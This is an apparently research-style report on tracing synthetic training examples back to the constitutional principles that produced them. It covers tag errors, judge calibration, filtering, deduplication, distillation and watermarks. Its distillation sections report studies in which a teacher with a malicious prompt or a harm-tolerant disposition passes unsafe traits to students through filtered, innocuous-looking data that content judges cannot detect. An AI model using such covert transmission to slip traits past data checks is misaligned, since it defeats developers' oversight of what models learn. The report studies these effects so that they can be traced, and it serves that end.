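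Instructions help somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same level of certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with changed certainty fell from 51% to 40%, and the remaining errors were about equally likely to raise or lower certainty. The evidence on temperature is mixed. Mohamed and colleagues found that low temperatures preserved facts better, but in Belem and colleagues' tests a temperature of zero changed the certainty of more sentences.

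None of these experiments used principle tags, and in most of them the model had only the previous version to work from. Their results therefore apply better to style-only rewriters than to pipelines like Baines and colleagues', where the prompt includes the assigned rule at every stage, so the model can restore what an earlier draft left out.

### What small losses add up to

Even a reliable pipeline produces many wrong tags if it is large enough. Call a tag true if the finished text still applies the principle it names. Suppose an example goes through four stages, each of which keeps a true tag true 95% of the time, independently of the others. The share of true tags at the end is

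0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

In a dataset of 10 million examples, about 1.85 million would have a wrong tag.

The 95% is made up, and the total also depends on the assumption that stages fail independently. Only 500,000 tags end up wrong if every stage fails on the same difficult 5% of examples, compared with 2 million if the stages all fail on different examples. Later stages may also correct earlier errors. If each stage makes 5% of the correct tags wrong but corrects half of the wrong ones, about 870,000 tags (8.7%) are wrong after four stages.

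Multiplying short-run error rates can also be misleading in practice. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and merging them again. Claude Opus 4.6's documents scored 94.2% for similarity to the originals after two edits and 73% after 20. The score after 20 would have been about 55% if every further pair had done the same proportional damage as the first. The ranking of models also changed between two and 20 edits, so the early results were a poor guide to the later ones.

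Most of the damage came from a few severe errors. This is worse for tags than the same amount of damage spread thinly, because deleting one sentence can remove the principle while leaving the rest of the conversation intact. Judges may also miss such a deletion. When Laban and colleagues had a general-purpose judge compare documents, its scores only moderately matched those of software written for each document type.

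### Checking a sample

A developer doesn't need to guess these rates or read 10 million examples. They can draw examples at random, have people decide whether each text applies its tagged principle, and use the share that do as an estimate. With *n* checks and a true share *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 81% of tags are true, checking 1,000 tags gives a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The size of the dataset hardly affects this margin, so it is about the same for 10 million examples as for 100,000.

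An overall figure can hide a principle whose tags are mostly wrong, so the developer also needs an estimate for each principle. The table shows roughly how many checks that takes for a constitution with 40 principles, if about 81% of the tags are correct.

| Margin of error | Checks per principle | Checks for 40 principles |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 60 | 2,400 |
| ±5 points | 240 | 9,600 |
| ±2 points | 1,500 | 60,000 |

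At three minutes each, 9,600 checks would take one person 480 hours. The developer has to sample separately for each principle, because a simple random sample of 9,600 from 10 million examples would include only about ten for a rare principle that has 10,000.

With 40 estimates, about two will probably fall outside their margins by chance. To be 95% confident that all 40 are within five points, the developer would need about 640 checks per principle, or 25,600 in total. Starting with 60 checks per principle is more efficient. About 49 of the 60 would pass for a principle with 81% of its tags true, compared with about 30 for one with 50%. The principles with the least accurate tags would therefore stand out, and the developer could use the remaining checks on those.

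The developer can find out which stage caused the errors by checking each example's stored draft as well as the finished version. Suppose that in 200 pairs, the draft applies the principle and the rewrite doesn't in 12 cases, with the reverse in three. Rewriting then made 12 correct tags wrong and corrected three, and the rewriter's prompt is the obvious place to look for the cause.

### Correcting for a fallible judge

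Using a model as the judge makes thousands of checks cheap, but its mistakes bias the estimate. A standard correction, due to Rogan and Gladen in 1978, uses two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of true tags that it passes, and its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of false tags that it rejects. If the judge passes a share *p* of all tags, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the corrected estimate of the true share as

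*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Suppose a lenient judge passes 98% of true tags but rejects only 60% of false ones. If 81% of tags are really true, the judge passes 0.98 × 0.81 + 0.40 × 0.19, or about 87%. Taken at face value, that would mean 1.3 million wrong tags in 10 million instead of 1.9 million. The correction recovers the right figure:

(0.87 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.47 / 0.58 ≈ 0.81

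The developer has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have checked. These estimates are uncertain too, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends confidence intervals that include this uncertainty, which can be large. In a random calibration set of 500 examples, only about 95 would have false tags, so the estimated specificity could easily be 50% or 70% instead of 60%. The corrected share of true tags would then be 77% or 84%. The 500 human checks alone would give a margin of about 3.5 points, so the judge adds nothing if the developer only needs a single overall figure.

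The judge becomes useful when one calibration set serves all 40 principles. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports tests in which the correction stayed accurate when the share of positive cases differed between the calibration set and the data being judged, while a competing method was off by up to 14 points. A developer can therefore add extra false tags to the calibration set to measure specificity better, and apply the result to principles with different shares of true tags.

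But this works only if the judge is equally good at recognising every principle. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that sharing a calibration set between groups needs its own justification. Suppose the judge rejects 90% of false tags for admitting ignorance, which is easy to recognise, but only 40% for human oversight, which looks much like general caution. If 81% of the tags are true for both principles and the developer assumes the judge rejects 60% of false tags for both, the corrected estimates would be 71% for admitting ignorance and 88% for human oversight. The developer would then spend time fixing the wrong principle. Checking a few dozen false tags for each principle would reveal a difference this large in rejection rates.

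The easiest way to get enough false tags is to swap the tags of unrelated examples. But a judge will reject a politeness tag on a conversation about medical doses more easily than an honesty tag on a reply that lost the word "probably" in rewriting, so specificity measured on swapped tags will be too high. Calibration sets should include rewrites that people have judged to no longer reflect their principle.

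The correction also becomes less stable as the judge gets worse, because the denominator approaches zero. If the judge passes true and false tags equally often, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined.

Even an accurate estimate doesn't show which tags are wrong. The developer could run the judge on the whole dataset and drop every example it rejects. With the lenient judge above, this would remove 1.14 million of the 1.9 million wrong tags and about 160,000 true ones. About 91% of the remaining tags would be true, but 760,000 would still be wrong.

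## What do filtering, deduplication and mixing do to the link?

Dropping the examples a judge rejects also changes how many each principle has left. Developers then usually remove duplicates and mix the rest with other data. These steps don't change the text of the remaining examples, so correct tags stay correct. But they can skew the dataset towards some principles, leave an example with only one of its two sources, or delete the tags.

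### What a filter removes

Lowet and Kurzeja report that only 1,960 of the 4,000 advice scenarios for their corpus (49%) became finished conversations, compared with 16,321 of 18,000 story drafts (91%).

Claude refused to draft a prompt for about 10% of the advice scenarios. Filters for named AI products and personas removed many more, as did caps on stock phrases such as "Deployment context:". Each conversation also had to score at least 9 out of 10 for fitting the constitution and 8 for realism, but the researchers don't list low scores among the main causes of loss. Most of the lost conversations therefore probably didn't conflict with the constitution. Refusals affected the stories less, because they were rare and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the stories that Claude Opus 5 wouldn't.

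This difference matters for tracing because only the advice conversations have a single source section. Filtering reduced their share of the items from 18% to 11%.

With 100 scenarios for each of 40 principles, the average principle kept 49 conversations. Lowet and Kurzeja don't give the number for each principle, and it may have varied a lot. When they ran nearly the same pipeline on the handbook about careful work, Claude refused only 3% of the time and 1,995 of 3,000 scenarios survived (67%). If survival depends this much on the document, it probably depends on the section too. Claude seems more likely to refuse a scenario about evading oversight than one about giving honest feedback. A 10% refusal rate comes to about 400 scenarios, enough to remove every scenario for four principles if the refusals were concentrated there.

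### How filtering changes each principle's share

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 examples from a principle about admitting ignorance and 1,000 from one about human oversight. A quality filter keeps 90% of the first group and 45% of the second, leaving 900 and 450. The first principle's share of the data has risen from half to two thirds.

In general, if principle *i* starts with *n*ᵢ examples and the filter keeps a fraction *k*ᵢ of them, its share afterwards is

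share of *i* = *n*ᵢ*k*ᵢ / (sum of *n*ⱼ*k*ⱼ over all principles *j*)

A second filter with the same preferences would skew the mix further, leaving about 810 and 203 examples, or 80% and 20%. Checking a sample of the tags would not reveal this, because every tag is still correct.

The developer can restore the balance by generating more oversight examples or by using each of the 450 twice. Neither will help much if the filter removed a particular kind of example. If it rejected high-stakes scenarios as unrealistic, the 450 remaining examples are mostly mild cases, and a second batch that went through the same filter would be mostly mild as well.

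A filter can also link examples to a principle that had no part in writing them. Suppose a model writes conversations without any principle in its prompt, and a judge whose prompt contains a principle about admitting ignorance keeps only the conversations in which the assistant does so. The principle affects which conversations enter the training set but doesn't change their text. The record should name the principle in the judge's prompt separately from any principle in the writing model's prompt.

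Selection like this can hide a causal link if the developer throws away the rejected examples. Suppose the developer generates 1,000 conversations with the principle about admitting ignorance and 1,000 without it. The assistant admits ignorance in 900 of the first group and 300 of the second, and the judge removes the rest. The assistant now admits ignorance in every remaining conversation in both groups, so the principle seems to have no effect on what the model writes. The effect shows only in the survival rates of 90% and 30%, which the developer can't calculate without knowing how many conversations the judge rejected from each group.

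The record of a rejected example should list every check it failed, because a developer who relaxes one filter will want to know which examples come back. Lowet and Kurzeja report that their caps on stock phrases affected 760, 1,297 and 338 records. These total 2,395, but the whole process lost only 2,040 advice scenarios. Some records may have contained several of the phrases, or may have been stories. The totals don't show how many conversations would return if the researchers lifted one cap. Refusals need an entry too, even though they leave no example to save.

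### When duplicates have different sources

Developers remove duplicates so that a model doesn't keep training on the same text, and this can greatly shrink a dataset. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) combined 31 public datasets into 8.7 million examples. Filtering by length and language and removing duplicates left 570,000, or about one in 15.

They removed duplicates in two rounds, first by deleting exact repeats of a question. This suited their aim of collecting varied questions but would be a poor choice for data generated from principles. Two pipelines might answer the same question, one following a principle about honesty and the other a principle about kindness. Matching by question would delete one of them, even if the two answers had nothing in common.

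The second round used MinHash, a fast way to estimate how many short runs of text two examples share. If *A* and *B* are the sets of runs in two texts, their similarity is

*J* = (number of runs in both *A* and *B*) / (number of runs in either)

Li, Shang and colleagues used runs of eight and treated a similarity above 0.7 as a duplicate. If the runs are eight words long, a 100-word reply has 93 of them, and a copy that lacks the word "probably" somewhere in the middle has 92. The two share 85 of 100 distinct runs, so their similarity is 0.85. The software would delete one of them, although only the original follows the principle about labelling guesses.

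Lowet and Kurzeja looked for near-duplicates with a looser threshold of 0.5 and found none in their finished corpora, perhaps because they had Claude invent a separate scenario for each conversation. Duplicates are more likely when a developer merges datasets built from the same material.

Suppose a merged dataset contains the invented church conversation twice. One copy came from the principle about admitting ignorance and the other from a principle about directing users to better sources. The deduplication software keeps one copy with its tag, often the one it read first. If the developer later withdraws the principle on that tag and deletes its examples, the other principle will lose an example it produced independently. To avoid this, the surviving copy needs both tags.

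But two tags could also mean that both principles were in the same prompt. In that case, withdrawing either principle removes part of what the model was working from. A plain list of tags doesn't show whether the example came from both principles together or from each separately.

### Recording "both" and "either"

Database researchers have a solution to this problem. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gives each row of a database its own variable and uses algebra to record how a query builds new rows from old ones. Multiplication means the new row depends on several sources together, as when a query combines a row from one table with a matching row from another. Addition means any one of several sources would have been enough. This happens, for example, when a query leaves out a column and two different rows become identical.

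The same notation works for training examples. Suppose a model writes an example with principles *a* and *b* in its prompt, and another run produces the same text from principle *c* alone. After deduplication, the source of the surviving example is

*ab* + *c*

The developer withdraws a principle by replacing its variable with 0. Withdrawing *b* gives *a* × 0 + *c* = *c*, so the example stays in the dataset with *c* as its only source.

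| Withdrawn | What remains of *ab* + *c* | What happens to the example |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | *c* | It stays, with *c* as its source |
| *c* | *ab* | It stays, with *a* and *b* as joint sources |
| *b* and *c* | 0 | The developer removes it |

No simple rule gives these results from a plain list of the tags *a*, *b* and *c*. If the developer deleted every example with a withdrawn tag, they would delete this one as soon as *b* was withdrawn, even though *c* could still account for it. If they kept every example with any tag left, they would keep this one after withdrawing both *b* and *c*, because it would still have *a*.

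Green and colleagues illustrate the same point with two rows that both depend on sources *r* and *s*. In their algebra, the source of the first row is 2*r*² + *rs* and that of the second is 2*s*² + *rs*. If someone deletes *s*, the second row disappears, but the first survives as 2*r*² because the query can build it from *r* alone in two ways. Green and colleagues were working on a system in which separate databases share data, and one of their aims was to carry deletions through correctly.

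These expressions form a commutative semiring, a system that follows the rules of school algebra but has no subtraction or division. The researchers proved that only such a system gives consistent results when someone rearranges a query in ways that shouldn't matter, such as merging tables in a different order. A developer can therefore combine training datasets in any order and get the same record of sources.

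The developer can also count the ways the example arose by replacing every variable in *ab* + *c* with 1, which gives 2. A filter multiplies an example's expression by 1 if it keeps the example and by 0 if it doesn't, so the expression for a surviving example doesn't record the filter. If a judge selected the example using principle *j*, the developer can record this by writing *j*(*ab* + *c*). If the developer later withdraws *j*, the whole expression becomes 0, and the developer knows to reconsider the example.

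This scheme fits language models less neatly than databases. A row that combines two others can't exist without both of them, but a model given only principle *a* might have written the same example. The term *ab* is therefore a recorded link, not a causal one. The algebra also helps little with stories written from the whole constitution, because withdrawing any one section would reduce their source expression to 0.

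Near-duplicates add another problem, because the expression treats the copies as interchangeable when their wording differs slightly. If deduplication kept the text written from *a* and *b*, withdrawing *b* should mean replacing that text with the one written from *c*. The developer can do that only if they kept the discarded copy.

### How UltraFeedback's principles got lost

Before mixing datasets, developers usually convert them to a common format and tend to drop columns that don't fit. This seems to have happened to UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each response was written under a stated principle.

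In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models from a pool of 17 respond to each. For every response, they drew a principle at random and put it in the model's system prompt. They had written one principle for each of several aspects of good behaviour, such as honesty and helpfulness, and GPT-4 had added ten more for each. One of the helpfulness principles is that the assistant should provide "accurate, relevant, and up-to-date information" (reproduced in Argilla's *principles*, part of the documentation for a data-generation tool). GPT-4 then scored all the responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

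The released dataset evidently includes the principles, because other researchers have used them to select data. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes an experiment on the 19,579 instructions whose principle is "Helpfulness". This description implies that each instruction has one principle, although Cui and colleagues drew one for each of its four responses.

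Many developers use a simplified version called UltraFeedback Binarized. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the developers of the open chatbot Zephyr made it by reducing each set of four responses to a preference pair, with the highest-scoring response as "chosen" and a random one of the other three as "rejected". *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives its size as 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, so about half of the original responses are gone. *iREPO* (2024) describes each record as two responses with their scores and doesn't mention a principle. Judging by these descriptions, the conversion dropped the principle field.

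Without that field, it is hard to tell what a model learns from a preference pair. The two responses always come from different models and usually from different principles. If each instruction had 11 equally likely principles, the two responses would have different principles in ten pairs out of 11. The chosen response may have scored higher because a better model wrote it or because its principle happened to suit GPT-4's scoring, and we can't tell which from the pair alone.

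The conversion also merged GPT-4's separate scores into a single label. *Helpful or Safe?* (ICML 2026) reports a test of these labels on 500 random pairs. Two general-purpose reward models, which score how good a response is, agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. A scorer trained to judge safety agreed only 45.2% of the time, just below the 50% expected by chance. A developer looking for examples of safe behaviour therefore can't assume that the chosen responses provide them.

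In this case, the lost principles can probably be recovered. The original dataset is public, so anyone can look up a prompt and response there and copy the principle across. This wouldn't work if the conversion had altered the text. The lookup would also return two principles if two models had written the same short answer under different ones, and the right entry would then include both.

### Adding general data

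Developers rarely train on generated examples alone. To train a reward model, Cui and colleagues combined 340,025 comparisons from UltraFeedback with 409,677 from three datasets of human preferences. If they had kept a column for the principle behind each comparison, it would have been blank for 55% of the 749,702 comparisons.

In a merged dataset, a blank principle field can mean that no principle was involved or that nobody recorded one, so each case needs its own value. An example with either value can still match the content of a principle, such as one about admitting ignorance, because people admit ignorance in many ordinary conversations.

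Adding general data also reduces each principle's share of the mix. The 450 oversight examples from earlier would make up less than 0.05% of a mix with a million general examples. But counting examples can be misleading, because training may repeat some more often than others, and long examples usually affect training more than short ones.

Lowet and Kurzeja trained for 16 passes on their constitutional corpus. They stopped training on the control corpus early, once further passes no longer helped on a held-out set. The two corpora are almost the same size, so a reader could not tell from a list of their contents that one was used for more passes than the other. The manifest therefore has to record how many passes the run made and how many copies of each example it used.

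Longer examples count for more in training because training usually gives every token the same weight, as it did in Lowet and Kurzeja's runs. Suppose the 900 surviving examples about admitting ignorance average 400 tokens and the 450 about human oversight average 1,200. The oversight examples are then a third of the total but contain 540,000 of the 900,000 tokens, or 60%.

Outsiders may struggle to work out even how many examples a run used. Lowet and Kurzeja report 261 training steps per pass with 64 documents per step, or about 16,700 documents. Their constitutional corpus has 18,281, and the only held-out set they describe contains 128. That leaves about 1,450 documents unaccounted for. A manifest for each run would show which documents these were and which principles they came from.

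### Packing examples together

Many developers also pack several documents into one training sequence, the fixed-length block of text that a model processes at once. They join documents end to end and cut the result into equal blocks, because padding short documents with blank tokens would waste computing power. A block of 8,192 tokens would hold three advice conversations of the average length in Lowet and Kurzeja's corpus (about 2,600 tokens each) and the beginning of a fourth.

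If the training log identifies only the block, anyone tracing an example finds three or four conversations that may all come from different principles. The log needs to record where each conversation starts and ends within the block, including any that continue into the next block. The conversations can also affect each other because, unless the developer prevents it, the model can use the first conversation in a block as context while it learns to predict the second.

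Packing complicates experiments that remove a principle's examples and retrain the model. Removing one conversation moves every later one forward, so many end up in different blocks with different neighbours. The new training run differs from the old one in more than the missing examples. The developer can limit this by keeping the original blocks and excluding the removed conversations from the text that the model learns to predict.

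### What a graph of datasets can show

When a dataset has lost its tags, its documentation may still list the datasets it came from. A lineage graph combines this information for many datasets, with a point for each dataset and an arrow from each source to the datasets built from it. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory have published two large lineage graphs, made with nearly the same method.

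| Graph | Date | Starting datasets | Datasets in the graph | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenDataArena* (2025) | December 2025 | 70 | 411 | 941 |
| *Tracing the Roots* | April 2026 | 83 | 430 | 971 |

*Tracing the Roots* used language models to build its graph. The models read each dataset's page on the hosting site Hugging Face, along with any papers, blog posts and code repositories the page led to. They listed the source datasets and recorded how the dataset was derived from each one, their level of confidence and the supporting evidence. They then did the same for each source, stopping at datasets that had no sources or dated from before 2020. People reviewed the low-confidence links.

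The graph is good for finding problems that affect whole datasets. Li, Shang and colleagues found that 46.48% of the dataset open-instruct-v1 was redundant, because it included another dataset, self_instruct, both directly and through a third one. In the algebra above, the source of such an example is *s* + *s*, or 2*s*. Both routes into the dataset start from *s*, so withdrawing *s* should remove the example.

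They also found that UltraFeedback contains 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This fits Cui and colleagues' statement that they included the test's questions. A model trained on UltraFeedback may do well on TruthfulQA because it has already seen the questions.

However, a graph like this can't show which principle an example came from. UltraFeedback is a single point, though it contains more than 250,000 responses written under dozens of principles, and the arrow to its binarized version is the same for every response. Adding Claude's constitution to the graph wouldn't help much, since an arrow from it to Lowet and Kurzeja's corpus would show only that some part of the document led to some part of the data.

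The graph also depends on what people wrote about their datasets. Li, Shang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't recover a source that a dataset's creators failed to mention or deliberately hid. A developer who describes the finished data but not the prompts leaves no trace of the principles. When a description was vague, the models sometimes defaulted to labelling the link "Direct Inclusion", meaning that the new dataset contains the old one unchanged. This is risky for tracing principles because it suggests that the old tags still apply even if someone has rewritten the examples.

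A dataset graph can still help locate where the tags might be. Someone who has only UltraFeedback Binarized could follow the arrow back to the original dataset and recover the principles there. If somebody had paraphrased the responses in between, the graph would still lead to the right dataset, but finding the matching response in it would take guesswork.

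## Does the link survive distillation into another model?

A model trained on tagged examples may then act as a teacher, writing examples to train the next model. This is called distillation, and it can pass on a principle even if no prompt includes it. The record of a new example can correctly name the teacher that wrote it. But the teacher's behaviour comes from everything it trained on, so its name only links the example to a whole corpus rather than to a specific principle.

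### From one principle to a whole corpus

Suppose a developer trains model A on 4,000 conversations, 100 from each of 40 principles, each accurately tagged with its principle. The developer then has A answer 10,000 new questions with no principle in its prompt, and trains model B on the answers. One question is about the age of a village church, and A says it doesn't know.

To trace that answer, the developer goes through four records:

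1. The answer's record names the snapshot of A that wrote it.
2. A's record names its training run and manifest.
3. The manifest lists the 4,000 conversations.
4. Their tags name 40 principles.

Each record is accurate, but the search returns the complete list of principles, as it would for the other 9,999 answers. The 100 conversations about admitting ignorance are the most obvious possible source of the habit, though A may have learned it in pretraining.

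In Chang and Zhu's chain, this answer is both a behaviour *b* of model A and a training item *x* for model B. To find the principle behind it, the developer has to work out which of A's training examples made A answer that way, which is behaviour attribution. The low-compute test for a causal link, deleting the principle from the prompt, no longer works because the prompt contains no principle. The developer would have to retrain A without the 100 conversations and ask about the church again.

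The list of source corpora grows with each generation. If model B also trains on answers from a second teacher, all of its output traces back to both teachers' corpora.

### What the first generator already knows

Even the first generation of data has this problem, because the model that writes it has already been trained. Anthropic has trained Claude models with constitutional methods since 2023. The first Claude model to write data from the 2026 constitution can't have trained on data written from it, so its values came from elsewhere, presumably including the earlier list of principles. Even with the new text in the prompt, those earlier principles probably influenced the data, especially where the new text left the model some choice.

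The choice of generator can matter even when the instructions stay the same. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok-4-Fast and Claude Haiku 4.5 each wrote 1,000 rows of data from one template. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on each set and compared the results. They concluded that Gemini had preserved compassion-related values better, and suggested its broad training as the reason. The three models differ in too many ways for the test to confirm that explanation. A tag naming only the template would be identical on all 3,000 rows, so it would not record which model wrote each one.

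### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher's traits can also pass through text that has nothing to do with them. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
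2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student, usually a copy of the same base model, on those numbers without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite. For comparison, a control student trains on numbers from a model that never had the prompt.

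The original study found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the Qwen result and extended it to politicians. A student trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher mentioned Trump in about 78% of replies, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

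The effect is also unreliable. In the same project, Ministral 8B showed almost no transfer, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. Nief and colleagues found that the student's system prompt affects transfer too. Students of a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of replies when trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. With a ChatGPT system prompt in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%. When the training and testing prompts differed, it never exceeded 20%.

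Nief and colleagues also saw the effect disappear when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA), and concluded that the add-on causes the effect. That conclusion looks too strong, because Tang, Anand and Paulo later got transfer while training all the weights of a small model (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

Cloud and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect the effect only between models that start from the same weights. Under certain conditions, training such a student on its teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's. They also found no transfer between models that started from different weights. Tang and colleagues tested whether the shared start is necessary with families of small Pythia models, in which they could vary the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data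 separately. They counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than that of every control student.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
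| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much larger with one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers one explanation. It reports that pushing a model's internal activations towards a trait helps it predict text from a teacher with that trait, but most reliably when the teacher is the same model, so part of the signal seems to be specific to each model. A company that fine-tunes one base model repeatedly, using each version to write data for the next, is close to the first row of the table. A developer who trains an open model on Claude's text is closer to the last row.

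The trait that appears in a student may also differ from the teacher's. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found that small datasets from a tiger-loving teacher could produce a student that preferred lions. The teacher's animal gained the most for only two of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) similarly reports that related traits often gain more than the teacher's own. A developer who notices a new preference in a student therefore can't trace it just by looking for a teacher that had it.

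Small trials can miss harmful traits for the same reason. Dong and colleagues gave a teacher a malicious system prompt and trained students on its filtered, unrelated output. Model judges rated 2.0% of answers unsafe for a control student, 10.7% for a student trained on 10,000 examples, and 33.7% for one trained on 40,000. When they gave a teacher several traits at once, the traits competed, which makes it hard to predict what a teacher with dozens of principles would pass on.

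### Traits that pass through correct answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used a more realistic training pipeline than one based on random numbers. They made two versions of a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to reach a goal. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly. They then trained smaller models with different bases on the answers, none of which involved harmful requests or refusals.

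The students later chose between reaching an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harm 51.5% of the time after training on the cautious teacher's answers and 28.1% after training on the other teacher's. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher and almost absent when Granite was trained on that teacher's answers. The training also didn't consistently change how often students complied with harmful requests, so they had picked up a particular way of making trade-offs rather than a general disregard for safety.

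Much of the signal was in about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Many of those were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Tang and Yen excluded these tokens from training and compared the result with excluding the same number of random tokens. The gap between students fell by 64% for Granite and 28% for Qwen.

Rewriting didn't remove the gap either. Each of the three student models paraphrased all the answers, and in all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the cautious teacher's student remained the more cautious one. The choice of rewriter also affected the students, which a record that names only the first writer wouldn't show. Training on the unmodified Qwen3-32B's answers lowered the Qwen student's harm avoidance by 14.5 points when Ministral-8B had rewritten them, and raised it by 18.6 when Granite had.

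### Why the generator belongs in the record

A judge tagging these answers by content would find correct science and might assign them a principle about accuracy. A better judge would probably not help. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish number sequences generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from those generated by a control model. Given one sequence from each model, the classifier would have ranked the pair correctly about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

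Part of the signal may be visible only across thousands of examples. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which a judge could not have detected from any single sequence. These sequences still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models.

A record of which model generated each example is useful even if no one notices the signal. If a developer learns that one snapshot of model A accepts too much risk, they can use the record to find and replace everything that snapshot wrote or rewrote, including the science answers. The record shows which examples could have carried the trait, but not whether they did.

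The developer should also keep the teacher's manifest, because the teacher's behaviour doesn't fully predict what a student will learn from it. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears either at the beginning or at the end. The teachers ended up with about the same preference, but those that had read it at the beginning passed much less of it to their students. In this experiment the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token, so the result may not apply to pipelines in which the teacher writes the text.

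### Identifying a teacher from its student

If the generator field is missing, a classifier may still be able to identify the model from the text. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to match single responses to one of eight models from different families. Their classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. After a full paraphrase and the removal of formatting and punctuation, it was still right 56% of the time. Related models are harder to tell apart. The same method distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two snapshots of one assistant, trained on different editions of a constitution, could be even harder to tell apart.

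Someone who has only the student faces a different problem, especially if other developers have trained it further. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, developed a method for this called SCOUT. It needs only text from the student and from a list of candidate teachers:

1. The student and every candidate answer the same prompts.
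2. Software replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five, such as determiner, adjective, noun.
3. It averages each candidate's counts into a profile and drops the patterns that vary least between candidates.
4. It measures how far the student's responses are from each profile.
5. It adjusts each distance for how close the other candidates usually are to that profile, so that a candidate with a generic style doesn't win by default.
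6. It picks the closest candidate, or none if the lead is too small.

The researchers tested SCOUT on 12 public models descended from two students of DeepSeek-R1. Ten of the 12 had gone through further training without any new R1 responses. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 on each of four sets of prompts, two about maths and two conversational. It correctly ruled out R1 for the two base models from before distillation. A competing method that compares the student with its original base also identified all 12 on maths, but none on one conversational set and four on the other.

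In a separate test on newly distilled students, SCOUT also had the option of naming no teacher. It identified the teacher of 18 of 19 maths students and 15 of 19 conversational ones. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the list of candidates, it never named a wrong one.

These are strong results for a method that uses only outputs, but accuracy fell sharply when the list of candidates included models closely related to the teacher. Later fine-tuning can also hide the source, so Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher doesn't prove that nobody used it.

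SCOUT identifies a teacher, not a principle. It relies on grammatical habits, which a teacher probably shows whether it is writing about honesty or human oversight. To get closer to a principle, an investigator would need the teacher's training records, and those would lead only to a whole corpus.

### Could a watermark carry the tag?

A developer can also put a signal in the text deliberately. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices that someone with a secret key can detect. In a common scheme, the key and the last few tokens determine a number *R* between 0 and 1 for every possible next token. If the model gives a token probability *p*, the software picks the token with the highest value of

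*R*^(1/*p*)

Suppose "perhaps" has a probability of 0.6 and "probably" has 0.4, and the key gives them *R* values of 0.5 and 0.8. Their scores are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.31 and 0.8^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.57, so the model writes "probably". Across many keys, each word still appears in proportion to its probability. But the chosen words tend to have high *R* values, which the key holder can recalculate and check.

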